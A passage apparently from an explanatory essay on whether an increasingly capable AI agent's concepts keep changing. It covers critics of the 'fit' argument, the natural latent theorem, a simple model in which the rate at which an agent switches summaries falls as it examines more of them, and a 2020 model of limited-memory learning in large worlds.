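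Critics reply that nobody can measure this fit directly. Scientists can check a theory's predictions, but a theory can predict well and still be wrong about what exists. Physicists were also satisfied with their concepts in the late nineteenth century, shortly before a revolution in physics. Defenders accept that the argument isn't proof, and that progress may have slowed in some fields only because human methods no longer work there. In that case, an AI system with different abilities might bring rapid change.

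The natural latent theorem answers part of the critics' reply, because it can guarantee that an old concept survives in a new model even if no one knows which model is closer to reality. But it cannot guarantee this when a scientific revolution shows that an old regularity is false.

The historical argument also relies heavily on physics, and if physics were settled, its basic laws would undergo no further revolutions. High-level concepts can keep changing even then, as ECMWF's revision of "convective rain" shows.

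Shifts can continue forever while becoming increasingly rare. Suppose an agent examines possible summaries one at a time, in random order, and adopts each one that is better than all those before it. The chance that the *n*th summary is the best so far is 1/*n*. On average, the agent changes its summary about 6.5 times while examining the first thousand, and only about 6.9 more times while examining the next 999,000.

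Rising intelligence could cancel out this slowdown. Each doubling of the total number of summaries examined leads to about 0.69 more changes, however many the agent has already examined. If the total doubles every year, the agent changes its summary about once every 17 months, indefinitely, even though changes become rarer per summary examined. This assumes that better summaries never run out and that switching takes no effort. If the agent must relearn what it built on the old summary each time it switches, it will ignore small improvements and switch less often. The changes stop if the agent finds a summary that can't be improved on. The causal states are such a summary for an agent that predicts a whole stream and has room for all of them.

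*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with limited memory who tries to learn which of many possible states the world is in. If memory grows faster than the number of possible states, the decision-maker's losses eventually vanish. For example, if the number of states grows as the square root of memory, a hundredfold increase in memory provides ten times as much memory per state. If the number of states grows at least as fast as memory, the losses don't vanish, and under a further assumption performance eventually gets worse even as memory increases.

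In that second case, the model's decision-maker hardly ever chooses most of the available actions in the long run, and it effectively ignores almost all the possible states, whatever method it uses to update its memory. An agent in a world far too large for it may therefore settle into a narrow set of concepts and ignore most of the world, instead of constantly revising those concepts.
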